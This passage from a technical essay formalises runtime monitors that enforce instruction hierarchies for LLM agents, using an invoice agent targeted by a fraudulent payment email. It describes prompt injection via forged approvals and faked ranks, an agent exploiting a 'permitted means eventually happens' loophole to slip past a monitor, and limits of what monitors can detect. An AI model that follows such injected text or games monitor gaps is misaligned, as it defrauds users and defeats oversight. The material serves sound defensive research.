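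An email saying that the register rule has lapsed must not switch the rule off, so the monitor should accept a revocation only from a source that ranks at least as high as the instruction being revoked. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) formalises similar limits for laws and contracts, with rules that define when a rule change counts as enacted.

Some instructions apply only for a time, such as "during the audit, pay nothing above 1,000 euros". In *Reasoning about Normative Update*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan study norms of this kind, where a norm is a rule about what an agent must or must not do. The norm takes effect when its condition becomes true and stays in force until a deadline. A monitor can treat the instruction as issued when the audit starts and revoked when it ends.

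An instruction is active if no conflicting instruction of higher authority is in force:

$$active(i):=inforce(i)\land\neg\exists j.\,\big(inforce(j)\land r(j)>r(i)\land conflict(i,j)\big)$$

The agent complies if no action breaks an active prohibition, and if an active instruction of sufficient rank authorises every consequential action:

$$\Box\,\forall a.\,\big(do(a)\to\neg\exists i.\,(active(i)\land forbids(i,a))\big)$$

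$$\Box\,\forall a.\,\big(do(a)\land consequential(a)\to\exists i.\,(active(i)\land authorises(i,a)\land r(i)\geq need(a))\big)$$

Here $do(a)$ means the agent takes action $a$, and $need(a)$ is the lowest level that may authorise it. For example, a user may authorise a payment, but only the developer may authorise deleting the supplier register.

The monitor evaluates the formulas at the moment of the action, so a prohibition that arrives after a payment doesn't make the payment a violation. Like other past-time rules, the formulas give a result before the payment goes out, as long as something else supplies the facts about conflict, prohibition and authorisation. MonPoly can compare the ranks directly, while for DejaVu a designer can list which level outranks which.

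The two requirements restrict what the agent does but don't require it to act, so an agent that ignores the user and pays nobody satisfies both. A duty to act needs a separate rule with a deadline, like the earlier rule about entering payments in the ledger within an hour.

The word "may" is also ambiguous. If the developer writes "you may pay invoices", the user can still add "don't pay the caterer", and the agent can respect both. The finance lead's "you may pay B", however, lifts a prohibition. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti, 2021) calls an explicit permission of this kind strong, whereas a weak permission is just the absence of a prohibition. If a designer recorded the developer's "may" as lifting prohibitions, it would cancel the user's instruction about the caterer, because the developer ranks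 higher.

### An email that says finance has approved

Suppose the fraudulent email now adds that the finance lead has already approved the payment.

| Event | What the monitor records | State of the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's prompt | The register rule, at developer level | Register rule active |
| User types "settle today's invoices" | The request, at user level | Both active |
| Inbox tool returns the email | "Pay B", at the level of tool output | Not yet clear whether "pay B" conflicts with the rule |
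| Register lookup returns account A | registered(A) | "Pay B" conflicts with the register rule and is not active |
| Agent calls pay(B, 4,800 euros) | The payment | The active register rule forbids it: violated |

The user's request is also active, but an authorisation from the user does not cancel a prohibition from the developer. The agent therefore may not pay B, even if the request is read broadly enough to cover that payment. A payment of 4,800 euros to A would meet both requirements.

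The sentence about finance has no effect because the rule depends on the fact approved(B, 4,800 euros), and the monitor should record that fact only when the finance lead approves through a channel that identifies them. If a designer derived the fact from any text that mentions an approval, the monitor would evaluate the formula correctly and still allow the fraud. Similarly, OpenAI says that lower-level content should not influence how the model itself interprets higher-level principles.

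A harder case is a user who writes "finance approved it by phone". The user has more authority than an email but lacks the finance lead's authority, and the finance lead may be another user of the same application. A scale with one level for all users can't distinguish them. The designer has to add levels or record who sent each message.

### When an overridden instruction had itself overridden another

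The formula for $active(i)$ follows Kariyappa and Suh's definition, so it shares the oddity described earlier: the user's "pay everything now" removes the default of paying on the due date, even though the developer's ban on early payment has removed the user's instruction. A recursive definition avoids this by letting only active instructions override others:

$$active^*(i):=inforce(i)\land\neg\exists j.\,\big(active^*(j)\land r(j)>r(i)\land conflict(i,j)\big)$$

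Whether an instruction is active depends only on instructions of strictly higher rank, so the definition isn't circular. The monitor can start at the top level, where no instruction can be overridden, and work down one level at a time. The developer's rule is active, so the user's instruction isn't. No active instruction then conflicts with the default, so the default comes back into force. This return of an overridden rule is called reinstatement.

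Assume that the developer's prompt also makes paying invoices the agent's job, so that every payment has some authorisation. The two definitions then differ on late payments:

| Payment | Plain definition | Recursive definition |
|---|---|---|
| Before the due date | Violated | Violated |
| On the due date | No breach | No breach |
| A week late | No breach | Violated |

Without that general authorisation, the plain definition is instead too strict. It leaves no active instruction that authorises any payment, so the monitor would flag even a payment on the due date.

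The word "applicable" in OpenAI's detailed procedure of October 2025 makes its definition recursive. But a sentence a few lines earlier gives the plain definition, which excludes any instruction that conflicts with a higher-authority one. The procedure is more precise, so the recursive reading seems better. A designer should also record which version of the document the monitor encodes, because Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 revision updated the chain of command, and under the 2025 text a model should follow the version OpenAI trained it on. New examples in the revision could have settled questions like reinstatement, but Mowshowitz criticises many of them because their answers are overdetermined, which gives little guidance in difficult cases.

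Reinstatement doesn't extend to messages at the same level. Suppose the user writes "pay on Friday", then "pay now", and the developer forbids payments today. OpenAI's text lets a later message supersede an earlier one even if the later one is not applicable, so "pay on Friday" stays superseded and the agent has no instruction from the user about when to pay. The formulas give the same result because they treat the second message as revoking the first. This result is reasonable if the user has changed their mind, but many users would rather pay on Friday than not at all, so it would be better for the agent to ask.

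The recursive definition can also restore something the user specifically rejected. Suppose the default is to email payment notices, the user writes "send them by text message, not by email", and the developer forbids text messages. If the monitor treats the user's sentence as one instruction, the developer's rule overrides all of it and the email default returns. If the monitor splits the sentence, "not by email" still blocks the default. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an instruction as the smallest unit of natural-language command that influences the model's behaviour, so one message can contain several. The recursive definition works much better with units of that size.

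### Conflicts that need three instructions

Both definitions test instructions for conflict in pairs, which is not always enough. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a puzzle from the literature on norms. A captain orders the heating on in winter. A major, who outranks the captain, orders the window shut in winter. A colonel, who outranks both, orders the window open whenever the heating is on.

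The invoice agent could receive instructions with the same structure. The application's default is to pay invoices on the day they arrive, the user says not to email suppliers today, and the developer requires the agent to email the supplier whenever it pays. The agent can obey any two of these instructions, but not all three. A test for pairwise conflict finds no conflict and leaves all three active.

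Liao and colleagues compare three procedures for deriving what the soldier must do, and each gives a different answer from the same ranks.

| Procedure | How it works | In the puzzle | For the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Repeatedly apply the highest-ranking order whose condition already holds, unless it causes a contradiction | Heating on, window shut | Pay, send no email |
| Reduction | Guess an outcome, keep the orders it triggers, and check that ranking them gives the same outcome | Heating on, window open | Pay, send the email |
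| Optimization | Starting from the highest rank, keep each order that can be obeyed together with those already kept | Window shut, no order to heat | Send no email, no instruction to pay |

Greedy breaks the developer's rule, the highest of the three. Reduction keeps the default but breaks the user's instruction, which outranks it. Optimization gives up only the default, which seems closest to the purpose of an instruction hierarchy. A monitor could implement Optimization by testing each instruction against the whole set of higher-ranking instructions already kept, rather than against one at a time. Somebody then has to judge whether whole sets of instructions are compatible, which is harder than judging pairs.

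### Compiling exceptions into the rules

The rules themselves can also encode precedence, so that no separate ordering is needed. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, describes a simple procedure that writes each rule as a conditional, then adds the negated condition of the overriding rule to the rule it overrides. The invoice rule already has this form, because it combines "Never pay an unregistered account" and "with the finance lead's approval, the agent may" into a single rule that forbids the payment only if there is no approval.

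The same works across levels. Suppose the user says "pay nothing to the caterer", the developer says "during an audit, pay every outstanding invoice", and the platform says "if the bank reports an outage, pay nothing". The compiled user rule is

$$\Box(\neg audit\to\neg pay\_caterer)$$

This uses the developer's original condition, so it produces the plain definition. To produce the recursive one, the designer has to compile the rules from the highest authority down. The developer's condition first becomes $audit\land\neg outage$, and the user's rule then applies if there is no audit or there is an outage.

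Compiled rules work well for a developer with a few fixed rules and for an engine like DejaVu, which then needs no ranks. But they get longer as the number of conflicts grows. If each of $n$ rules conflicts with every rule above it, the plain version adds $n(n-1)/2$ conditions, or 1,225 for fifty rules. The recursive version can grow much faster. If each rule copies in the full compiled conditions of those above it, the $k$th rule contains $2^{k-1}$ conditions, or 2,048 for the twelfth. A program can often simplify these, or compute each condition once and reuse it, but the result no longer resembles the sentences people wrote.

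Rules that arrive during a run cause a different problem, because each new instruction can change the conditions of older rules. The designer's program then has to recompile those rules and restart the monitor with the new formulas. The monitor has no stored history for parts of a formula that it was not tracking before, so if a new rule depends on whether the agent has ever read a confidential file, the monitor must reread the trace from the beginning. Fornara and colleagues keep exceptions as separate rules instead of adding conditions to norms already in force, which would change the norms while agents may be reasoning about them. The formula for $active^*(i)$ has a similar advantage, because a new instruction is just another event.

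### Governatori's objection to temporal logic

Governatori introduced the compilation procedure in the course of an argument that temporal logic might be unsuitable for norms altogether. He imagines a privacy act with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
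3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses the organisation for collecting it, but that collection was still never permitted. Collecting the medical information is therefore illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, and they all agreed.

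To express the act in LTL, he needs a formula for "permitted". In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, an action is normally permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. If a prohibition of $A$ is $\Box\neg A$, its negation is $\neg\Box\neg A$, which is equivalent to $\Diamond A$. "Permitted" has become "happens eventually". With $A$ for collecting personal information, $B$ for destroying it, $C$ for a court order and $D$ for collecting medical information, his formulas are:

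| Governatori's formula | Intended meaning | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\neg C\to(\neg A\otimes B)$ | Without an order, A is forbidden, and B compensates for a breach | Without an order, either A never happens or B follows a breach |
| $C\to\Diamond A$ | With an order, A is permitted | With an order, A will happen |
| $\Box\neg A\to\Box\neg D$ | If A is forbidden, so is D | If A never happens, D never happens |
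| $\Diamond A\to\Diamond D$ | If A is permitted, so is D | If A will happen, D will happen |

He adds the operator $\otimes$ for compensation. The organisation's run satisfies all four formulas. The first holds because destruction follows the collection. The second doesn't apply because there is never a court order. The third requires nothing at the time of the collection because $A$ happens, and the fourth holds because $D$ happens too. The formulas therefore classify an illegal run as compliant.

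An invoice agent could exploit the same mistake. Suppose the agent may change a supplier's contact details only if it is permitted to pay that supplier. It pays without permission, recovers the money in time to be excused, and also changes the contact details. A monitor that treats "permitted to pay" as "pays at some point" would accept the change.

### The published reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation of "permitted" is wrong, not LTL. A court order that permits a collection doesn't predict that the collection will happen. They classify the runs directly, here with the first formula slightly shortened:

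| Class of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | $\Box(C\lor(\neg A\land\neg D))$ |
| Weakly compliant: every illegal collection of personal information is later compensated | $\Diamond(\neg C\land A)\land\Box((\neg C\land A)\to\Diamond B)\land\Box(\neg C\to\neg D)$ |
| Violating | $\Diamond(\neg C\land(D\lor(A\land\neg\Diamond B)))$ |

Every run satisfies exactly one of the three. The organisation's run is violating because it contains $D$ without $C$.

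Governatori partly anticipated this. He concedes that only one formalisation fails and agrees that $\Diamond$ is a questionable way to express permission, but argues that LTL cannot express permission at all without it. He says one could work out which runs are legal and derive formulas from them, but humans would then already have done the normative reasoning. He also notes that the paradox appears in standard deontic logic, so switching to a logic with an explicit permission operator does not by itself avoid it.

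For monitoring, the reply succeeds on the main point, because a monitor has to recognise violating runs and LTL can describe them exactly. Governatori is right that someone first had to notice that section 3 depends on the court order, but with three sections that takes a few minutes, and the resulting formulas cover every possible run.

His point has more force for an agent that receives new instructions as it works, because nobody can do all the reasoning beforehand. With the precedence formulas, part of the reasoning happens during the run. A prohibition in these formulas is a fact about a message, and an action is not prohibited at a given moment if no active instruction forbids it. This does not depend on whether the agent ever takes the action, so the paradox does not arise.

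Compensation needs more care than the weakly compliant formula gives it. Suppose an agent makes two wrongful payments and then recovers one. If "recovered" is a single yes-or-no fact, that one recovery satisfies $\Diamond B$ for both. As with approvals, the remedy is to bind each recovery to its payment, for example by invoice number. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) addresses a related problem by adding variables that record when something happened, along with conditions for violation, deadline, repair and punishment, so that a repair belongs to a particular violation. Alechina, Dastani and Logan point out that real rules would set a time limit for compensation. Without one, a monitor can't tell whether the agent will reverse a wrongful payment.

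### Logics designed for norms

*Norm specification and verification in multi-agent systems* reviews the many languages researchers have developed for norms. The alternatives to ordinary logic that matter most for precedence are defeasible, meaning that a conclusion stands unless there is a reason against it, so it can be withdrawn when new information arrives. In ordinary logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion, so exceptions have to be written into a rule's conditions.

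Formal argumentation is one defeasible approach. A program builds a chain of rules for each conclusion, and when chains reach contradictory conclusions, it has to rank them. In the officers' puzzle, the chain for opening the window runs through the captain's order and then the colonel's. It beats the major's order if the program ranks chains by their last link, here the colonel's order, but loses if it ranks them by their weakest link, the captain's. Liao and colleagues prove that these two rankings correspond to Reduction and Greedy, respectively, when every norm has a different rank. Someone using a defeasible logic therefore still has to decide how precedence works, but the logic makes that choice explicit.

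Fornara and colleagues built a monitor of this general kind. Its norms are rules such as "a vehicle that enters the restricted area of Milan between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay 6 euros within 24 hours". At each new event, the monitor first draws logical consequences from what has happened and then applies the norms. Exceptions run before the norms they affect, and exceptions to exceptions run earlier still. This order produces reinstatement, meaning that an exception that has been cancelled no longer blocks the norm.

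The first step would be useful for agents, because it lets a rule about a general kind of action cover more specific ones. If a designer records that scheduling a transfer is a kind of payment, a ban on payments also covers scheduling transfers. Fornara and colleagues tested a prototype on their various types of norm, translating them by hand into the input language of its rule engine. They criticise LTL because it is limited in computing how norms change over time. That criticism applies most strongly to yes-or-no formulas with the rules built in, and much less to first-order formulas that treat instructions as data.

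In King's framework, by contrast, a higher-level institution regulates the rules that lower-level ones may adopt, as a human rights charter constrains national law. Applied to agents, a developer could forbid the user from issuing certain instructions, and the monitor could report a forbidden instruction when it arrives, before the agent acts.

### Twelve levels of authority

The formulas work for any number of levels, and some applications need more than the usual few. In a group chat, administrators and ordinary members are all "users", and coding agents receive instructions from configuration files and installed skills. Zhang and colleagues propose marking each instruction in the text with its own rank and explaining at the start how to resolve conflicts. Their benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. In 427 tasks, the model writes a short program under conflicting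 style rules, such as rules about indentation. The other 426 add conflicting constraints to prompts from 46 real-world agents.

The best of thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. By comparison, OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. A model can fail most of the benchmark's tasks and still pick the right instruction in most conflicts, because it must satisfy every winning instruction to pass a task. A coding task has about six of them, so a model that independently followed each one 90% of the time would satisfy all six only 53% of the time.

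A separate experiment on the coding tasks kept the number of winning instructions fixed. Accuracy was 6.8 to 24.1 points lower on the hardest version, which had twelve levels and up to eleven conflicts, than on the easiest, which had six levels and no conflicts. Levels and conflicts increased together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. More reasoning helped. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the high setting. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

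Irrelevant details of the notation affected the models, and this is the most relevant result for monitoring. When Zhang and colleagues changed the numerical ranks by up to three while keeping their order, 16.4% of GPT-5.4's coding tasks changed between pass and fail. Some of that may be ordinary randomness between runs. But a program that compares ranks gives the same answer for 82 and 61 as for 80 and 63, and the benchmark uses such a program to determine which instructions should win.

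That program's task is easier than a real monitor's because the conflicts between instructions are already identified. For the tasks based on agent prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and checked alternatives that exclude each other, and people validated the results. The highest-ranking instruction in each group therefore rules out all the others, and the plain and recursive definitions agree. Reinstatement can occur only when the lowest instruction is compatible with the highest, as in the due-date example.

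Zhang and colleagues also assume that a trusted party assigns the ranks. They warn that an attacker could mark malicious text with a high rank. A monitor can avoid this by taking ranks from the application's own record of where each instruction came from and ignoring any marks in the text.

### What a program can compute and what needs judgement

| Part of the formula | How the monitor can obtain it |
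|---|---|
| Time of issue | From the trace |
| Rank | From the recorded source and a ranking that the developer sets |
| Revocation | From the trace if the user presses a "cancel" button; by judging meaning if they write "actually, leave it for now" |
| Prohibition | By calculation for rules about named tools and arguments; by judging meaning for free text |
| Conflict | By calculation if both instructions are already formulas; otherwise by judging meaning |
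| Scope of an authorisation | By calculation for explicit limits; otherwise by judging meaning |

Rank and time in force can therefore be expressed formally, but conflict and scope mostly depend on what people meant, which a person or another model has to judge from the text. A program can detect some conflicts using the automata described earlier. It joins the two instructions' LTLf formulas with "and", compiles the result into an automaton and checks whether the automaton accepts any trace. If it accepts none, no run can satisfy both instructions. This check detects the conflict between "always send a receipt" and "never send a receipt", but not a request that exceeds what the developer had in mind.

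Scope is the hardest part for the invoice agent, because "settle today's invoices" doesn't specify whether to pay a late fee or an invoice that looks like a duplicate. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the model and user should share a clear understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, including money spent, and when it must pause for approval. An application could collect some of this in a form, such as a maximum of 10,000 euros today, no late fees and no second payment on the same invoice number. A monitor can check payments exactly against these answers, though the user has to answer more questions before the agent starts.

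## What can a monitor never decide from the run it is watching?

Even if a monitor receives correct facts about which accounts are registered, which approvals are genuine and which instructions conflict, it observes only one run, and only the part that has already happened. These two limits leave some questions that no monitor can decide, whatever logic it uses.

### Three verdicts

The verdicts "satisfied", "violated" and "undecided" come from a three-valued version of LTL by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, rebuilt its theory and checked the proofs in Isabelle/HOL. Let $u$ be the run so far and $w$ any infinite continuation. The verdict on a rule φ is

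$$[u\models_3\varphi]=\begin{cases}\text{satisfied} & \text{if } uw\models\varphi \text{ for every } w\\ \text{violated} & \text{if } uw\not\models\varphi \text{ for every } w\\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first two verdicts are final because they hold however the run continues. A run so far that gives "satisfied" is called a good prefix, and one that gives "violated" is called a bad prefix. For the invoice rule, the run up to the register lookup is neither, and the run up to pay(B, 4,800 euros) is a bad prefix.

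The verdict on a combination of rules doesn't follow from the verdicts on its parts. Suppose one instruction requires the agent to pay invoice 12 at some point and another forbids ever paying it. Before the agent does anything, each rule is undecided. But no continuation satisfies both, so $\Diamond pay_{12}\land\Box\neg pay_{12}$ is violated from the start. A monitor that checks the rules separately reports nothing until the agent pays, which may never happen.

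Some monitors rewrite the formula after each event into whatever remains to be checked. Amjad and colleagues proved that this gives exactly the three-valued verdict, provided the monitor detects every remaining formula that is always true or always false. A monitor with a weaker simplifier may reach its verdict late, but the verdict won't be wrong.

### Which rules can a run settle?

| Rule | Formula | Can a run so far prove it satisfied? | Can a run so far prove it violated? |
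|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay an unregistered account without approval | $\Box\,\forall p.\,(pay(p)\to\blacklozenge ok(p))$ | No | Yes |
| Eventually send the report | $\Diamond report$ | Yes | No |
| Pay nothing until the user confirms, and get the confirmation | $\neg pay\;U\;confirm$ | Yes | Only if a payment comes first |
| Start with a register lookup | $lookup$ | Yes | Yes |
| Every request is eventually answered | $\Box(request\to\Diamond answer)$ | No | No |

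In the first rule, $ok(p)$ means that account $p$ is in the register or has the finance lead's approval. No finite run can prove that this rule is satisfied, because the agent could always later pay an account that is neither in the register nor approved. The rule is a safety property, which means that every run that violates it has a bad prefix. The second rule is a guarantee property, which means that every run that satisfies it has a good prefix. It is also a liveness property, so no finite run can refute it.

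Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof is short. For a property $P$, let $\overline{P}$ be the set of infinite runs that have no bad prefix for $P$. Then

$$P=\overline{P}\cap\big(P\cup\overline{P}^{\,c}\big)$$

where $c$ marks the complement. The set $\overline{P}$ is a safety property by construction. To see that the part in parentheses is a liveness property, take any finite run. If some continuation lies in $P$, that continuation is in the set. If none does, the run is already a bad prefix, so all its continuations lie outside $\overline{P}$ and are again in the set. Either way, the finite run hasn't refuted it.

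The rule about the user's confirmation splits along this line:

$$\neg pay\;U\;confirm\;\equiv\;(\neg pay\;W\;confirm)\land\Diamond confirm$$

A monitor can report a payment that comes too early, but not a confirmation that never comes. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) proves the general result that a monitor for a property $P$ reports exactly the same violations as a monitor for its safety part, $\overline{P}$, so the liveness part adds no violations that a monitor can report.

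The last rule in the table is the extreme case, because the monitor's verdict is always "undecided", however long it watches. After any finite run, the agent could answer at every later step, which would satisfy the rule, or it could never answer again while requests keep arriving, which would violate it.

### Degrees of monitorability

A property is monitorable if, after any finite run, some continuation could settle whether it holds. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a prefix "ugly" if no continuation can settle this, so in their terms a monitorable property has no ugly prefixes. Bartocci and colleagues attribute this definition to Pnueli and Zaks, but Amjad and colleagues credit them with a weaker one, which requires only that at least one finite run settles the property.

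Amjad and colleagues arranged these notions in a hierarchy, and each class below is strictly larger than the one above it.

| Class | Requirement | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly monitorable | Every run gets a final verdict at some point | Start with a register lookup |
| Safety or guarantee | Every violation shows in a finite run, or every satisfaction does | Never pay an unregistered account |
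| Obligation | An "and"/"or" combination of safety and guarantee properties | Never pay an unregistered account, and eventually report |
| Monitorable | No finite run rules out a later verdict | Either every request is eventually answered, or a person takes over |
| Weakly monitorable | Some finite run gets a verdict | In a single job, eventually report; as a standing service, eventually answer every request |

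A rule can be monitorable even if a monitor can never report a violation of it. The rule about a person taking over is monitorable because a takeover at any time would satisfy it permanently, but that is the only verdict a monitor can reach. If the agent ignores a supplier's question forever and nobody steps in, the agent has broken the rule and the monitor never reports it. An operator who wants alarms therefore needs to know whether a rule's violations have bad prefixes.

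Monitorable properties stay monitorable under "and", "or" and "not", so a company can combine monitorable rules from several teams without checking that the result is monitorable. Weakly monitorable properties lack this guarantee, and joining two of them with "and" can produce a rule that a monitor cannot decide from any run.

The last rule in the table is still worth monitoring for agents that do single jobs. Ciccone and colleagues proposed a monitor for such cases that also detects when it will never reach a verdict. It runs two ordinary monitors side by side, one for the best safety approximation of the rule and one for the best guarantee approximation. If the agent starts as a standing service, the first monitor establishes that no violation verdict is possible, and the second rules out a satisfaction verdict. The combined monitor then stops and reports this, which is more useful to an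 operator than months of "undecided".

A deadline is usually the better remedy. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, contrast "every request is eventually followed by a grant" with the same rule limited to five time units. A monitor can detect every violation of the limited rule, as long as time keeps advancing. They also give a test that a designer can apply to the text of a formula, after writing "always" and "eventually" in terms of "until". If every "until" without a time limit sits under an odd number of negations, a monitor can detect all violations. If the number is always even, it can detect every satisfaction. The rule about answering requests becomes

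$$\neg\big(\top\;U\;(request\land\neg(\top\;U\;answer))\big)$$

where $\top$ is always true. The outer "until" sits under one negation and the inner one under two, so the formula fails both tests. With a time limit on the inner "until", only the outer one counts, and the formula passes the test for violations.

### When the run has a definite end

Most jobs end, and the monitor then no longer has to consider infinite continuations. If the application records an "end" event, the monitor can use LTLf to give every rule a yes or no on the completed trace, even "every request is eventually answered".

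Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed a four-valued logic for unfinished runs. It replaces "undecided" with "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated", depending on whether the run would satisfy the property under LTLf if it stopped now. According to Bartocci and colleagues, Falcone and others proved that every linear-time property counts as monitorable with four verdicts of this kind, under a definition of monitorability that takes finite runs into account.

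These presumptions can flip at every event. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that alternates between on and off. The verdict for "on infinitely often" depends entirely on when observation stops. If a monitor of the invoice agent raised an alarm at each "presumably violated" verdict, it would raise one whenever a supplier asked a question and withdraw it when the question was answered. It is therefore best to report presumptive verdicts only at the end of the job.

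The designer has to define when a run ends. The model's own end-of-turn mark is a poor choice if the user often continues the conversation the next morning. An always-on agent may have no end at all, so the designer can set a deadline or divide its work into episodes, such as one for each invoice that ends when the agent pays or rejects it. If the agent's process crashes, the "end" event may never arrive, and a monitor without a clock can't distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one.

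### Detecting and preventing

A monitor that must prevent a violation, not just report it, has to act on the proposed call before the tool runs. The simplest model of such a monitor is Fred B. Schneider's security automaton, which follows a single run and halts it when the next action would break the rule. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, recall the classical result that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Halting is justified only when the next action would complete a bad prefix, which is a sequence of actions that breaks the rule whatever follows. The rule "eventually report" has no bad prefixes because the agent could still report later, and halting the agent before it reports would itself break the rule.

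Besides halting a run, the edit automata that Ligatti and colleagues introduced can suppress an action and let the run continue, or insert an action that the system did not take. An edit automaton could drop the payment to B and let the agent go on to the next invoice. It could also send a standard report if the job is about to end without one, and so enforce a rule that is not a safety property. To enforce "never pay without entering the payment in the ledger", it could hold back the payment until the agent submits the ledger entry, then release both.

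In practice, the automaton can insert only some actions. It can send a report from a template, but it can't write a sensible answer to a supplier's question, and it must not produce the finance lead's approval. Time also keeps passing when the monitor halts the run or suppresses an action, so a monitor that waits for a deadline to pass can only record the breach. To prevent the breach, it has to insert the missing action before the deadline.

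Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, describes two standard requirements for these monitors. Enforcement is sound if the resulting run always satisfies the rule, and transparent if the monitor leaves compliant runs unchanged or changes them only into equivalent ones. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that blocks every payment enforces the register rule. Transparency is harder to define for a language model agent, because even a harmless delay or an altered tool result becomes part of the model's input and may change its later steps.

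### Did the email change what the agent did?

All the rules so far describe a single run. Many people who worry about prompt injection want a different assurance, that untrusted text did not change what the agent did. Whether it did depends on how the actual run compares with one that didn't happen.

Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements hyperproperties. Whereas an ordinary property is a set of traces, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it applies to everything the agent could do. The classical example is noninterference. With $S$ as the set of all runs that the agent could produce, it requires

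$$\forall t,t'\in S:\;trusted(t)=trusted(t')\to actions(t)=actions(t')$$

or "if two runs have the same trusted inputs, the agent acts the same way in both". A counterexample consists of two finite runs, which makes this a 2-safety hyperproperty.

The requirement, taken literally, would forbid the invoice agent from doing its job, because the amounts and due dates come from emails. Pandey and colleagues use a weaker form that compares only runs that also agree on the information the agent may use. For invoices, that information could be the supplier's name, the amount and the due date. The account number in the email must then not affect the payment.

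No monitor can decide even this weaker requirement from one run. The proof uses two agents with identical prompts, tools and inboxes. The first runs a model fine-tuned on last year's payments, when the caterer still used account B, and it pays B whatever the email says. The second copies the account from the email, or from the register if the email names none.

| Agent | Email asks for payment to B | Same email without an account number |
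|---|---|---|
| Pays from habit | pay(B, 4,800 euros) | pay(B, 4,800 euros) |
| Follows the email | pay(B, 4,800 euros) | pay(A, 4,800 euros) |

When the email names B, both agents produce the same trace, message for message and call for call. The email's account number influenced only the second agent. A monitor that reads the trace must return the same verdict for both. If it reports influence, it raises a false alarm on the first agent. If it reports no influence, it misses the second. If it stays undecided, it hasn't answered the question, and more events don't help, because the two agents can go on behaving identically for as long as the inbox stays the same. ∎

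The register rule doesn't have this difficulty because it forbids paying an unregistered account without approval, whatever the reason, and both agents did so. Influence matters separately when every action is permitted, for example if an email marked "urgent" persuades the agent to pay a registered supplier ahead of twenty others.

Pandey and colleagues prove a more general version for agents that act partly at random. For any single observation a monitor might receive, they construct one agent that leaks and one that doesn't, either of which could have produced it. They also prove that a single-run monitor that never raises a false alarm detects no violations of this kind, because a set containing only one run always satisfies the requirement.

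They then tested this on language models acting as monitors. A calendar assistant is allowed to reveal when its owner is free, but not why the owner is busy. In one run a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10, while in the other it is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. When judging the steps one at a time, eight of nine models blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked a step in three trials. When shown both runs together, eight models detected the difference in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did in 17. The same models had blocked an openly forbidden email every time, so they were not simply permissive.

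Comparing runs helps, but runs can also differ by chance. If an agent picks at random between two equally suitable payment dates, two runs will differ half the time even if the email has no influence. The requirement then concerns probabilities, and a finite sample of runs can't conclusively prove a violation, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACE*. The comparison also depends on which differences count. When Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6, their first analysis found an apparent hidden signal, but it came from a difference in wording, and the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. After correcting the analysis, they found no leak in 80 episodes.

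### Replacing the comparison with a rule about one run

Since a monitor can't check influence directly, designers replace it with something that it can check. The bluntest replacement is to take dangerous tools away as soon as the agent reads untrusted text:

$$\Box(send\to\neg\blacklozenge read\_untrusted)$$

This is an ordinary safety property, which Dongol (2026) calls a fence in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. He compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. Dongol uses this definition instead of noninterference, which would reject even a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests as its owner wants. He proves that the agent is secure for every plan if the fence permanently revokes every tool an injection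 could call.

The theorem, which Dongol checked in Isabelle/HOL, assumes that a trusted planner fixes the tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted, that each injection can trigger only one call, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. It covers only data leaks, so it doesn't apply to an injection that makes the agent pay the wrong account without revealing anything. It also doesn't apply to an agent like the invoice agent, whose model chooses each call as it goes. A fence on payments would be unworkable for that agent anyway, because it would be unable to pay any invoice it had read.

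Approvals let an agent use a tool after it has read untrusted text, and Dongol's examples support the earlier advice to make approvals specific. If the user approves "the next email" without fixing its content, an injected call can use up the approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the real reply. If the user approves the exact text, the injected call goes through only if it would send that text. An attacker who can time messages may still learn that the private data equals the approved text, because the reply then arrives one step early.

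### Tracking where values came from

A less drastic approach, information-flow tracking, labels each piece of data with its source and checks the labels when the agent calls a tool. CaMeL isolates untrusted content from the component that plans the calls, while FIDES labels content by trust and confidentiality and checks each call's labels against a policy. For the invoice agent, a policy could accept an amount from an email but require the account to come from the register. The fraudulent call would then fail because B is labeled "inbox".

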